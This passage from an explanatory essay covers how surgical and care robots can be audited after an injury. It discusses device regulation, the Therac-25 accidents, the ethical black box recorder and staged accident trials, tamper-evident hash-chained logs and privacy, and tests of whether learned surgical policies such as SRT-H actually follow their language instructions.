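In the US, the maker of a device with a 510(k) clearance must submit a new 510(k) before introducing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker initially judges whether a change meets that threshold and, under FDA guidance, should document its reasons if it decides not to submit. A recorder that only copies signals from a cable might not require a new submission. Recording software that shares a processor with the arm's controller is more worrying, because it could delay a stop command.

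Since 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker describes future changes in the plan and needs no new submission for those that follow it. A maker could try to cover later additions to the log in its plan, but it would have to think of this before the robot was finished.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a maker must tell its notified body, the organisation that carries out conformity assessments, about planned substantial changes to its quality management system or to the range of devices that system covers. If the notified body has certified a device's technical documentation, the maker also needs its approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk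 AI system. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

These rules allow a recorder, but they make adding one slower and more expensive. The recorder may also mainly help people suing the maker, so many makers will probably wait until the next model to include one.

The Therac-25 shows both why delay is dangerous and why regulators want to review changes. AECL submitted its first plan for correcting the machine in June 1986 and its final revision in July 1987. In January 1987, another patient in Yakima received an overdose. According to an FDA report, AECL's quality assurance manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. But when the FDA checked the third revision, it found that the description of a new safety circuit reversed the "high"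 and "low" signals. An engineer hurrying to add a recorder to a finished robot can make the same kind of mistake.

### The case for designing the audit first

Fiazza and Fiorini (2021), in *Design for Interpretability*, argue that safety can't be "added" to an autonomous surgical robot at the end by patching problems in the interface between robot and surgeon. In their view, it has to come from consistency across the whole system during development. All modules should have access to the same information about the situation, and certifiers should examine how the robot makes decisions as well as how hard it can push. They want certification to verify at least the following:

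- The robot has a consistent hierarchy of default behaviours, so that people know in advance what it will do in any given error condition.
- It logs the data needed to recover from rare but foreseeable events during the operation, and it has recovery plans that it can adjust quickly enough.
- Methods based on models or medical knowledge independently check the conclusions that the robot draws from data-driven methods.
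- Comprehensive audit logs allow investigators to reconstruct the robot's decisions and confirm what it communicated to the user, and when.

The audit-log requirement covers much of what the milling robot's file lacks, including the reasons for the path and what the screen showed. Fiazza and Fiorini see such a log as a by-product of good monitoring. Surgeons can't watch attentively for hours while a robot works, so the robot has to monitor itself and alert them when something may be going wrong. A court would later need the same data the robot uses to do this.

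They also propose that designers define the boundary between surgeon and robot through "assume-guarantee contracts". These contracts also work between modules. For example, one might guarantee that a tracking camera's position readings are accurate to one millimetre, assuming the camera can see all its markers. If the cutter then goes astray, an investigator can trace the error to a particular module by checking whether the assumption held and whether the camera met the guarantee. Such contracts are very hard to add afterwards. If nobody wrote down what the camera was supposed to guarantee, the investigator has no agreed standard to compare its readings with.

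*Design for Interpretability* is a position paper, with no robot built this way and no measurements of whether the approach works. It is also mainly about safety, which differs from auditability, since a dangerous robot can keep excellent logs. It goes too far in arguing that nobody can substantiate a claim of harm without the data that the robot should have monitored during the operation. In Tyler, investigators established without such data that the machine had overdosed patients. The Marietta patient's experience fits Fiazza and Fiorini's argument better, since the maker and the hospital staff refused to believe that the Therac-25 could have caused her burn.

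Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from computer science, arguing that the tools available during a system's design are far more powerful than those that can be "bolted on" later. Reading a finished program's code is unreliable. The Heartbleed security flaw, for instance, was in publicly available code for two years before anyone noticed it. Testing covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Rice's theorem underlies both problems. For any nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

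Kroll and colleagues infer from Rice's theorem that observers can never be certain that a system has a desired property unless someone designed it to guarantee that property. The theorem doesn't support a claim this strong. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an engineer may still be able to prove something about one particular program, especially a simple one. Kroll and colleagues also accept that testing can establish facts about restricted classes of programs. Their more cautious claim, that overseers can't count on being able to certify a property later if designers didn't make that possible, is easier to defend.

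A medical robot is harder to audit in one respect than the systems Kroll and colleagues discuss. Those systems mostly take digital inputs, such as a loan application, which can be stored completely and processed again. This isn't possible for a robot that operates on a knee, because no record captures the knee completely.

Records of the design process can't replace records of operations. In *The EU Proposal for Regulating AI*, Fiazza interprets the 2021 draft of the AI Act as requiring an auditable trail for every step of design, development, validation and testing. Like the source code, this trail could show why the milling robot stops when a leg moves, but not whether a leg moved during a particular operation.

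The same-record test lets designers act on these arguments with fairly little effort. Before they fix the design, they can write down the questions that a surgeon, patient or investigator is likely to ask after an injury. For each question, they look for two sequences of events that would leave the same record but give different answers. If they find such a pair, they know which signal to add while it is still easy to do so. The method depends on designers thinking of the relevant events, and AECL's engineers were unlikely to have thought of an operator who corrected a typing error within eight seconds.

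### What outsiders can still recover

Physical evidence can settle some questions that the machine's record leaves open. In the January 1987 accident at Yakima, the operator forgot to remove a film from under the patient. The hospital physicist exposed another film with the turntable in the position for checking alignment, where the beam should never come on, and the two films appeared to match. A scan after surgery could show whether the milling robot's cutter removed the right bone, which the stored path can't show. A theatre camera might show who pressed the approval button.

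Investigators then inspected the code and found an explanation for the Yakima accident. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero, and it added one to the counter on each pass. Because the counter could only hold values up to 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Leveson and Turner consider this explanation fairly well established. But they also report confusion about whether the operator pressed the button in the treatment room or typed the command at the console, so finding the bug did not establish for certain what the operator had done.

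Bench testing has the same limitation. It can show that a machine is capable of a fault, which shifts the burden onto anyone who says the accident was impossible, but it can't by itself show that the fault occurred on a given day. In Tyler, the operator's memory connected the fault to the accident. Without it, the physicist might have tried thousands of harmless sequences, as the AECL engineers presumably did in March.

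Tests on a related machine can also help. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses on the Therac-20 blew whenever new students started using it. He experimented and found that certain editing sequences set off the same software error as in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off, so the error had been only a nuisance. Evidence from other machines is most useful when they share the same software and someone has noticed a pattern. A maker or regulator with reports from many hospitals can do this more easily than one injured patient can.

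Retrofitting can also work better than a strict reading of Fiazza and Fiorini suggests. Some Therac-25 users improved their own machines. Vancouver added a circuit, which AECL called redundant, to check the current from the electron gun. Halifax installed a fixed radiation detector that monitored the dose and the individual pulses, and Yakima was installing one by July 1987. These additions measured the beam itself, so they didn't depend on AECL's software, and they gave later patients a check that the original design lacked.

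A retrofit can generally capture only information that leaves the software. A device that copies the video signal to the surgeon's monitor would from then on record which warnings appeared and when. A sensor on the pedal could record when the surgeon presses it, and one on the stop button could record attempts to intervene. But the paths the planner rejects exist only in its memory, so to record them as they arise, the maker has to change the planner and then decide whether the change needs a new submission.

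## What can a robot's data recorder show, and can the record be trusted?

The best-known design for a robot's data recorder is the ethical black box, which Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argued that robots should carry a device that continuously stores sensor readings and internal status, like an aircraft's flight data recorder. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield says the law should require one in all robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that if a robot checks its plans against ethical rules, the recorder should also store the internal states of that check, so that investigators can find out what led to a wrong decision.

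### The draft standard

In 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* turned the idea into a draft open standard. It covers social robots, which interact directly with people, so it would apply to a care robot but not to a surgical one. The draft specifies only the data and their format, and Winfield himself calls it incomplete in *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022).

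A recorder that follows the draft holds one entry about the robot, including its maker and the contact details of a responsible person. Another entry gives the number of data entries and the times of the oldest and newest. The remaining entries hold operating data, and the recorder overwrites the oldest of them when the storage is full.

| Data | What the recorder stores | How often |
|---|---|---|
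| Movement | The position the software demanded of each motor, and the position the motor reached | About every 2 seconds |
| Short-range sensors | Touch and infrared readings | About every 2 seconds |
| Camera | A still image | About every 10 seconds |
| Conversation | The user's commands and the robot's replies, as text | Whenever they occur |
| Decisions | A numerical code for the robot's next action, with an optional reason | Alongside the sensor readings in the draft's example |

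The movement data are especially useful because they help show whether a fault arose before or after the software issued a command. If the software commanded a movement of two millimetres and the motor moved five, the fault lies somewhere after the command. If the software commanded five, an investigator has to look at the sensors and the software's decision.

Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) gives an example decision entry for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The entry consists of the code 2, the number 40 and the text "avoid obstacle right", which means the robot decided to turn left by 40 degrees because something was in its way. Each maker chooses its own codes, so an investigator also needs the list of what they mean.

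The draft's default timing is much too slow for surgery. A recorder that samples every two seconds could miss an entire Therac-25 overdose. The draft also makes every operating field optional, including decisions, so a manufacturer could follow it and still leave out most of what an investigator needs.

Data must flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't interfere with the robot. This rule conflicts with the advertised benefit of answering a user's "why" questions. If the robot's controller reads the recorder to answer them, the recorder is no longer passive, a point conceded in a footnote to the draft. A separate display that reads the recorder could avoid the problem. Even a one-way recorder can use a little of the robot's computing time, because the robot may have to answer requests for data. Winfield expected the e-puck robot's recorder to work this way, requesting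 data from a program running on the robot.

*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a similar recorder by Mitrevski and colleagues, which stores messages between a robot's software modules in a searchable database. It stores only the message types someone selected in advance. According to the same review, too much logging can slow a system down, and too little gives an incomplete picture of its behaviour.

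### How an investigator would read the record

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional accident. Rose, who lives in a retirement complex, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. Her care robot should raise the alarm but doesn't. A neighbour eventually finds her, and a paramedic sees the robot moving around aimlessly.

The investigators interview the people involved and extract the last 24 hours of data from the robot. The log contains no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot repeatedly lost its connection to the hub linking the sensors in Rose's home, including around the time she fell. The robot's navigation sensors were also producing bad data. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection several times, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

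They then use a method called why-because analysis. They list what happened and what should have happened but didn't, and draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. To test an arrow, they ask whether the effect would still have occurred without the cause. This produces separate chains for the fall and for the failure to raise the alarm. The robot played no part in the fall. The failure to raise the alarm was largely due to the hub, because even the alarm bracelet that Rose had forgotten to wear would have sent its signal through the hub.

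The log supplies only part of this explanation. The cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the log, so the case shows how the method works but not how often a real log would be this helpful.

### Trials with staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's RoboTIPS project has tested the recorder by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. The investigators, who don't know the script, inspect the scene, question the witnesses and read the robot's data.

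The first pilot, in April 2022, used a version of Rose's accident with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, reports that two investigators correctly worked out the robot's role from its data and some unreliable testimony. He withheld the details because the team wanted to repeat the scenario with new volunteers. In the full version that July, two other investigators also reached the right answer. In June 2023, a third group investigated a scripted case in which a toy robot dog had become a source of stress to a girl, partly because a software virus had changed its behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, and the investigators found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

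*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest published account of what a robot's data recorder can show. In February 2024, a volunteer playing a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton that its maker, Tribonix, had designed for rehabilitation. The exoskeleton's recorder was meant to store 12 values once a second. Six covered electrical signals from the arm muscles and the resulting commands to the motors, and the other six gave the position, torque and temperature of the elbow joints.

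In the script, Paul has a scuffle with his co-worker Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul later keeps lifting boxes without a supervisor, the exoskeleton stops responding, and a box hits him in the face. The team had deliberately disconnected the power. The two investigators interviewed six people before they looked at the data.

The investigators solved the second accident with high confidence. Every value in the log went to zero when Paul fell, and they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but they also report that a broken recorder could have produced them. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry which shows that the robot is switched on and working. The zeros were convincing largely because of the witnesses. Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped following his movements,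 and the paramedic found its arm too stiff to move. A faulty recorder alone wouldn't explain these observations.

It was harder to determine what happened in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, so Paul might not have pushed Mike, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle signals out of the log, and the investigators had little confidence in the conclusion. Even a little confidence may have been too much, because a shove can take less than a second and fall between two readings, and someone can push from the shoulder without bending the elbow.

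The investigators had trouble understanding the data from the muscle sensors and the control system, and asked for a tool that could plot the data or play them back. They wished they had read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete.

These trials show that people new to a case can use a robot's log, but they don't measure how much it helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without the log. The people who had developed the recorder also wrote the scripts and knew the right answers. The original plan in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) called for a neighbour with no background in robotics and a real healthcare professional as the paramedic, but in the pilot, staff of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory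 played every witness.

### The recorder for GARMI

*Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (Skerlj, Braun and colleagues, 2023) describes a recorder that researchers in Munich and Graz built specifically for healthcare. The recorder is for GARMI, a humanoid service robot that assists elderly people. The researchers interviewed and observed people with a stake in such robots, and analysed the ethical questions along with the EU's Medical Device Regulation and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). From this they derived four technical requirements and implemented them in the recorder.

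The approach differs from the ethical black box mainly in its intended users. Winfield and Jirotka designed their recorder for accident investigators. Skerlj and colleagues also wanted people without technical expertise to be able to follow what the robot did and hold someone to account, so their tool displays the interaction as well as logging it. For example, it shows a rehabilitation session in virtual, anonymised form, according to TUM's *Robotics in nursing care*. This is close to the playback tool the exoskeleton investigators wanted.

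Anonymising a session can remove evidence an investigator needs. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), which reports a trial audit of GARMI's vision software, describes a function that monitors the patient's face during rehabilitation exercises. If the software classifies the expression as pain, GARMI aborts the exercise and goes into standby. An anonymised replay could show that the robot stopped because the software had classified the patient's expression as pain, but without her face, nobody could check whether she was in pain or the software had misclassified a smile.

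### What surgical robots and operating rooms record

Surgical robots already produce much of the data that an ethical black box would store. A teleoperated robot has to measure the positions of the surgeon's hand controls and its own instruments many times a second to follow the surgeon's movements. Manufacturers also keep logs of errors and other system events, which their engineers use for maintenance.

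Researchers have used the motion data mostly to study surgical skill. For a public dataset called JIGSAWS, Gao, Vedula and colleagues (2014) recorded eight surgeons suturing, tying knots and passing needles on practice models with a da Vinci. The robot supplied 76 motion variables 30 times a second through a research interface from its maker, Intuitive. The variables cover the hand controls and the instruments, so an investigator with similar data from an operation could check whether an instrument had followed the surgeon's hand. The motion data alone wouldn't show what the instrument touched or what the surgeon could see.

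Other systems record the whole operating room. The OR Black Box, developed by the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov and colleagues in Toronto, combines video of the room, video from the camera inside the patient, sound and the patient's vital signs. *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020) covered 132 keyhole operations and reported medians per operation of 138 auditory distractions, 20 technical errors and 8 adverse events, such as bleeding. Most of the errors were presumably minor. The study did not test whether recording makes surgery safer, and it offers little evidence about robots because the surgeons operated by hand.

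An investigator would need both a room recording and the robot's log, with matching clocks, to establish that someone tried to stop the bone-milling robot and it didn't respond. The recording could show that an assistant pressed the stop button, and the log could show whether the signal reached the controller.

### How much storage a detailed log needs

Suppose the milling robot has 100 channels, such as motor positions, forces, tracker readings and the pedal. The recorder samples each of them 1,000 times a second and stores every value in 8 bytes:

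100 × 1,000 × 8 = 800,000 bytes per second

800,000 × 3,600 = 2,880,000,000 bytes per hour, or about 2.9 GB

A two-hour operation would take up less than 6 GB, so a 64 GB memory card would hold about 22 hours. For comparison, Winfield and colleagues say that a flight data recorder typically stores 17 to 25 hours, and that a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds.

Cameras and other rich sensors produce far more data. *Boxi* (2025) describes a research sensor unit for robots, with several cameras and laser scanners, that records about 25 GB in ten minutes, or 150 GB an hour. The internal states of a neural network can take up even more space. Saving a million internal values of 4 bytes each, 30 times a second, would take 432 GB an hour. An engineer could instead save the network's inputs and exact version and recompute the states later, provided the software gives the same result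 on every run.

Limited storage is a reason to record only some video and network states, but it no longer justifies leaving out the use of the pedal or stop button.

### Gaps and clocks

An investigator has to know that a log is complete before drawing conclusions from a missing entry. If the log shows no press of the stop button, nobody may have pressed it, or the recorder may not have been working. Numbering the entries consecutively reveals whether any were deleted or lost, and a regular "heartbeat" entry shows that the recorder was receiving data during a quiet period. Neither would reveal a broken wire between the button and the recorder, so the robot should also test that connection, for example by asking the surgeon to press the button before the operation.

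If a robot's clocks disagree, its record can place an effect before its cause. Suppose the tracking camera records the leg moving at 10:15:03.2, and the arm's controller records the cutter leaving its path at 10:15:03.0. The cutter appears to have gone astray first. But if the camera's clock was half a second fast, the leg moved at 10:15:02.7, before the cutter left its path.

The draft standard has a field for the robot's own time next to the recorder's time, so that an investigator can calculate the difference between the two clocks. A robot with several modules needs this comparison for each module, more than once per operation, because clocks drift. Some uncertainty always remains. If the clocks agree only to within a tenth of a second, an investigator can't tell from the log which of two events a twentieth of a second apart happened first.

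A mistake in the draft's example log illustrates the problem. A user tells a robot to halt and, several entries later, to run again. The "run" entry is between entries timed 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but it is timed 08:40:27.1, the same as the "halt" entry. This is almost certainly a copying error, but in a real log an investigator would have to find out whether the clock had jumped, the recorder had written the entry late or someone had edited it.

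### Making changes visible with a hash chain

A complete log with accurate clocks is still open to editing. Suppose the milling robot's log contains these three entries:

1. 10:15:02.1, pedal released
2. 10:15:02.9, cutter stopped
3. 10:15:03.0, "Stopped" shown on screen

The cutter kept running for 0.8 seconds after the surgeon took her foot off the pedal. Someone at the manufacturer might want to change the second timestamp to 10:15:02.2.

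A hash chain makes such a change detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte fingerprints. The same data always give the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

The recorder builds the chain as follows, where H is the hash function:

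1. It computes F₁ = H(entry 1) and stores F₁ with the entry.
2. It joins F₁ to the second entry and computes F₂ = H(F₁ + entry 2).
3. It does the same with the third entry, so F₃ = H(F₂ + entry 3).
4. It sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the manufacturer's control, such as the hospital or an independent time-stamping service.

To check the log, an investigator recomputes the chain from the first entry. If someone changed the time in entry 2, the investigator gets a different F₂ and therefore a different F₃, which doesn't match the copy held outside. Deleting or reordering entries also changes the result.

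The fourth step is essential because anyone who controls the recorder can edit entry 2 and recompute F₂ and F₃, and the new chain will look consistent. Only the outside copy exposes the change. The recorder should therefore send fingerprints often, perhaps once a minute, because until a fingerprint has left the robot, someone can still alter the entries it covers without detection. Storing one fingerprint for every second of data adds only about 115 kilobytes an hour.

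The draft standard for the ethical black box offers much weaker protection. Each entry has a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash function, which is good at catching accidental damage but does little against deliberate changes, because someone who edits an entry can calculate a new checksum. The checksums also don't depend on each other, so removing a whole entry leaves the others valid. Adding a chain would be fairly simple, even though the recorder overwrites its oldest entries. The recorder would have to keep the fingerprint of the last entry it overwrote as the chain's new starting point.

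A hash chain can't show that its entries are true. If the tracking camera measured no movement while the leg was slipping, the chain preserves the wrong reading. If the software logs "warning shown" whenever it sends a warning, the entry will be there even if the screen was black. The manufacturer could also have written software that records falsely favorable values from the start, and the chain would still verify. The best protection against false entries is a second source that doesn't depend on the same software, such as a retrofitted pedal sensor.

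### The privacy of patients and staff

A recorder in an operating room captures staff at work and unconscious patients. In a home or a hospital corridor, a robot may also record visitors who never agreed to it. A strict consent rule can limit where a robot works. In the hospital trial described in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024), the ethical approval kept the robot out of the main waiting room. It worked in a small side room, where it could see and hear only people who had signed a consent form.

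*Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends that robots collect only the data they need for their current tasks, process as much as possible on board, keep identifiable recordings for a limited time and let people inspect and delete their data where feasible. But nobody knows before an accident which data an investigator will need. Pedal presses and motor positions reveal little about a patient, and investigators can use them to answer many of the questions about control. A robot could record these signals all the time and save video only from the seconds around an unusual event, such as an emergency stop or one of GARMI's pain alerts.

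Deleting an entry breaks the hash chain, but encryption largely solves this problem. The recorder encrypts each patient's data with a separate key and computes the fingerprints from the encrypted version. To delete the data, the hospital destroys every copy of the key. Nobody can then read the entries, but the chain can still be verified.

Motion data reveal more about surgeons than about patients. Researchers can use them to study skill, as they have with JIGSAWS, and a hospital could use them to rank or discipline its surgeons. Staff who fear this may resist the recorder or switch it off. Aviation deals with the same fear by separating safety investigations from blame. Winfield and colleagues note that information from major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This reassures staff, but the same rule in medicine could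 keep an injured patient from using the best evidence of what happened to her. The rules on who can obtain a record in a dispute would have to settle that conflict.

The OR Black Box reduces the risk to staff by blurring faces and altering voices, and hospitals that use it typically delete the recordings after about a month. But blurring may hide who pressed the approval button, and some injuries, like the striped burn in Yakima, are discovered only after the evidence is gone. A hospital could keep the robot's log for years and delete the video after a month unless someone has reported a problem, but the video would still be gone if a patient first noticed an injury in the sixth week.

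## Can the decisions of a robot that learned from data be explained?

Suppose a robot's log is complete, its clocks agree and nobody has altered an entry. If the robot follows written rules, an engineer can often find the reason for an action by reading the log alongside the code. For example, they might find that a milling robot stopped because its tracker measured two millimetres of movement and the limit in its code was one.

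A learned policy is a program, usually a neural network, that maps sensor data to actions. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing it by hand, so a robot that uses one has no written rule to look up for a given decision. The policy computes an action a = f(o) from an observation o, such as a camera image, and the function f depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. An engineer who has the image and the exact network can usually repeat the computation and get the same action, but the steps in between are mostly multiplications and additions with no medical meaning.

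Suppose the robot clips the left one of two tubes. It may have recognised the duct it was supposed to clip, or it may have learned to start on the left regardless of what is there. The log would contain the same inputs and outputs in either case, so nobody can tell from the log alone why the robot chose that tube. An engineer who still has the network can find out more by feeding it other images, such as one with the duct on the right. Engineers therefore have to find the reason for an action by experiment, and a bad experiment can lead them to the wrong reason.

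### How SRT-H works

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), from Johns Hopkins University, seems to offer a shortcut to explaining its decisions because it produces instructions in plain English while it operates. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested it on the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal, using pig organs, and published the work as *SRT-H* in *Science Robotics* in July 2025.

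SRT-H has two layers, both neural networks. According to the news summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the upper layer, or planner, processes the five latest images from the endoscope every three seconds. It outputs a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a corrective instruction. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives "move the left gripper closer to me" as an example of a corrective instruction. The planner also sets a flag that determines which of the two instructions goes to the lower layer. The lower layer combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and computes roughly the next two seconds of movement.

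*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident, operated a da Vinci research system on 34 pig gallbladders. The work was divided into 17 tasks: grasping the gallbladder, placing three clips on each of two tubes, cutting each tube once, and returning to a home position after every clip and cut. The assistants recorded about 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recovery demonstrations, in which they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place, then corrected it.

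The trained system completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It also recovered from some of its mistakes. In one video, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once, and after a correction it clips only one. Kim and colleagues describe the operations as fully autonomous, "without human intervention". The instruments did move autonomously, but people loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors while the robot paused. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also reports that SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison.

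### Do the instructions explain the movement?

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* concludes that the language interface makes SRT-H's decisions interpretable. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* similarly presents models that explain their reasoning in natural language as a way to address the lack of transparency. Both views seem premature, because a language instruction is only one of the lower layer's inputs, and a neural network can learn to ignore an input.

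This is a realistic worry for SRT-H because the images in its training data often show which task comes next. If the left tube already has two clips, the next task is to place the third, and if the arm is holding scissors, the next task is to cut. A network could learn the right movements from the images alone, and the instruction would then only describe what the robot was going to do anyway.

*LangForce* (2026) shows that a good success rate reveals little about how a robot makes its decisions. Researchers trained a robot policy with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version that received the instructions.

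SRT-H's results are ambiguous in the same way. The planner chose the right corrective instruction from 18 kinds of movement only 70% of the time, yet the robot finished every operation. Perhaps the planner issued a better instruction three seconds later, or the lower layer relied on the images and didn't need a correct instruction.

A more direct test is to hold the image fixed and change only the instruction. For SRT-H, an engineer could do this on a computer without moving the robot:

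1. Take a stored image in which both tubes are visible and unclipped.
2. Run the lower layer with the original instruction, to clip the left tube, and save the movement it computes.
3. Run it again with the same image and an instruction to clip the right tube.
4. Check which tube each movement leads to.

If both movements lead to the left tube, "it was told to clip the left tube" doesn't explain why the robot went there.

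Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this kind of test on robots that pick up everyday objects. They kept the scene the same and named a different object that the robot could see and reach. They then counted which object the robot approached or tried to pick up:

| Policy | Setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
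| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four policies had succeeded in at least 97% of the simulated tasks of this type with their original instructions, so anyone who looked only at the success rate would have thought they followed instructions very well.

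The policies did respond to language, though. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. The wording affected how well the robot moved but rarely which object it chose. A test therefore has to measure where the robot moves, not only whether its movement changes.

These results don't show that SRT-H has the same problem. Kim and colleagues report that the two-layer design improved recovery from mistakes, which is some evidence that the instructions affect what the robot does. The test I've described for SRT-H would also be a little unfair. The assistants always clipped the left tube first, so the training data contained no instruction to start on the right. SRT-H might fail that test and still use its instructions in ordinary operation. Corrections make a fairer test, since the training data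 contain many of them and each one specifies a direction. An engineer can check whether "move the left gripper closer to me" brings the left gripper closer.

If a policy fails, its developers can retrain it or adjust its output. *CAST* (2025) adds training examples that pair the same observation with several instructions and a different action for each, so the policy can't choose the right action from the image alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes running the policy alongside a version that doesn't receive the instruction and amplifying the difference between their outputs. Either method changes how the robot moves, so using it on an approved robot could raise the same regulatory questions as any other software change.

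### Why did the planner choose that instruction?

Even if the lower layer follows every instruction perfectly, the planner's reason for choosing each one is unknown. Suppose SRT-H clips the wrong tube and the log contains "clip left tube". The log entry shows why the arm went left, but not why the planner picked the left tube, which is probably what the patient's surgeon wants to know.

The planner could not have learned to give reasons from its training data, because the data contain none. Hansen and colleagues took the task labels from the names of the recording folders. Each label records which task the assistant was doing, but nobody wrote down why it was the right task at that moment.

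The word "left" is also a problem. In the training data, the left tube was typically the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the right one the artery. The team excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as a duct and artery that crossed. The planner could therefore have learned to name the left tube without learning to identify a duct. In a patient whose tubes cross, it might give a fluent instruction to clip the wrong tube.

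Sometimes a person may give the instruction instead of the planner. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that SRT-H can respond to spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head". The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) also mentions voice commands during the operation. These commands were presumably given in training or other demonstrations, since Kim and colleagues report no intervention in the eight tests. In a hospital, however, the log would need to record whether the planner or a person gave each instruction, because the words could be identical.

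### Explaining a black box afterwards

Fiazza and Fiorini distinguish between examining a black box after it has been built and making the model interpretable. Examining the network leaves it unchanged, so it does not reduce its performance. Researchers can alter parts of an image to find out which ones matter, fit a simpler model that imitates the network, or train a "probe", a small program designed to extract a particular fact from the network's internal numbers.

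Probes can be badly misleading. Jiang and colleagues trained them on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to identify which object the instruction had named. The probes were right almost every time, but the robots usually went for a different object, because the information the probes found in the network didn't control the arm. An investigator who relied on the probe might report that the robot was reaching for the barbecue sauce when it was picking up the tomato sauce.

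Attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a network weights most heavily, did better in one example. The instruction named barbecue sauce, but the robot grasped tomato sauce, and the map showed that the network's attention had stayed on the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that the attention caused the choice.

The main argument against after-the-fact explanations is that they can be plausible but false, and a court or a patient has no way to tell. Defenders can answer that an explanation can be tested. If someone claims that the robot clipped a tube because of its width, an engineer can change the width in the image and rerun the network to see whether the decision changes. I think this is a good answer when the maker has kept the network and the inputs, and the altered image is realistic enough for the network to process normally. Otherwise,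 the explanation is mostly a guess.

An investigator also has a better chance of explaining a decision if the robot stored more than its final commands. You, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control*, planted a single rule violation in each of 2,496 test cases from a simulated eye-surgery robot. The outcome of the procedure alone was never enough to locate the violation. The final command was enough in 44.2% of cases, and a full record of the intermediate steps was enough in all of them. However, the researchers had written the rules themselves, and violations of such rules are much easier to find than the reason for a neural network's decision.

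### Checking an opaque policy against a contract

The robot described by You et al. also uses a neural network. They use fixed rules, which they call an action contract, to limit what the network's output can do, rather than trying to interpret the network.

The task is to inject a drug under the retina. At each step, the network proposes five numbers. While the needle is approaching the eye, three of them move it and two tilt it. Once the software has accepted the needle's line, the needle should only travel along that line, because moving sideways or tilting could injure the eye. The contract enforces this with a simple calculation:

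a = μ × clip(b, l, u)

Here b is the network's proposal after any adjustment near the target. The clip function keeps each number between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The mask μ is a list of ones and zeros that switches off movements that aren't allowed in the current phase.

Suppose the third number controls the advance, its upper limit is 0.4, and the network outputs (0.2, −0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0) during insertion. The contract changes this to (0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0). Another piece of ordinary code converts 0.4 into a distance along the line. Within 35 micrometres of the target, that code allows no forward movement.

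You and colleagues tested one network with and without these rules on 1,500 simulated eyes. They also tested a fuller system with separate network outputs for each phase and extra training on its failures:

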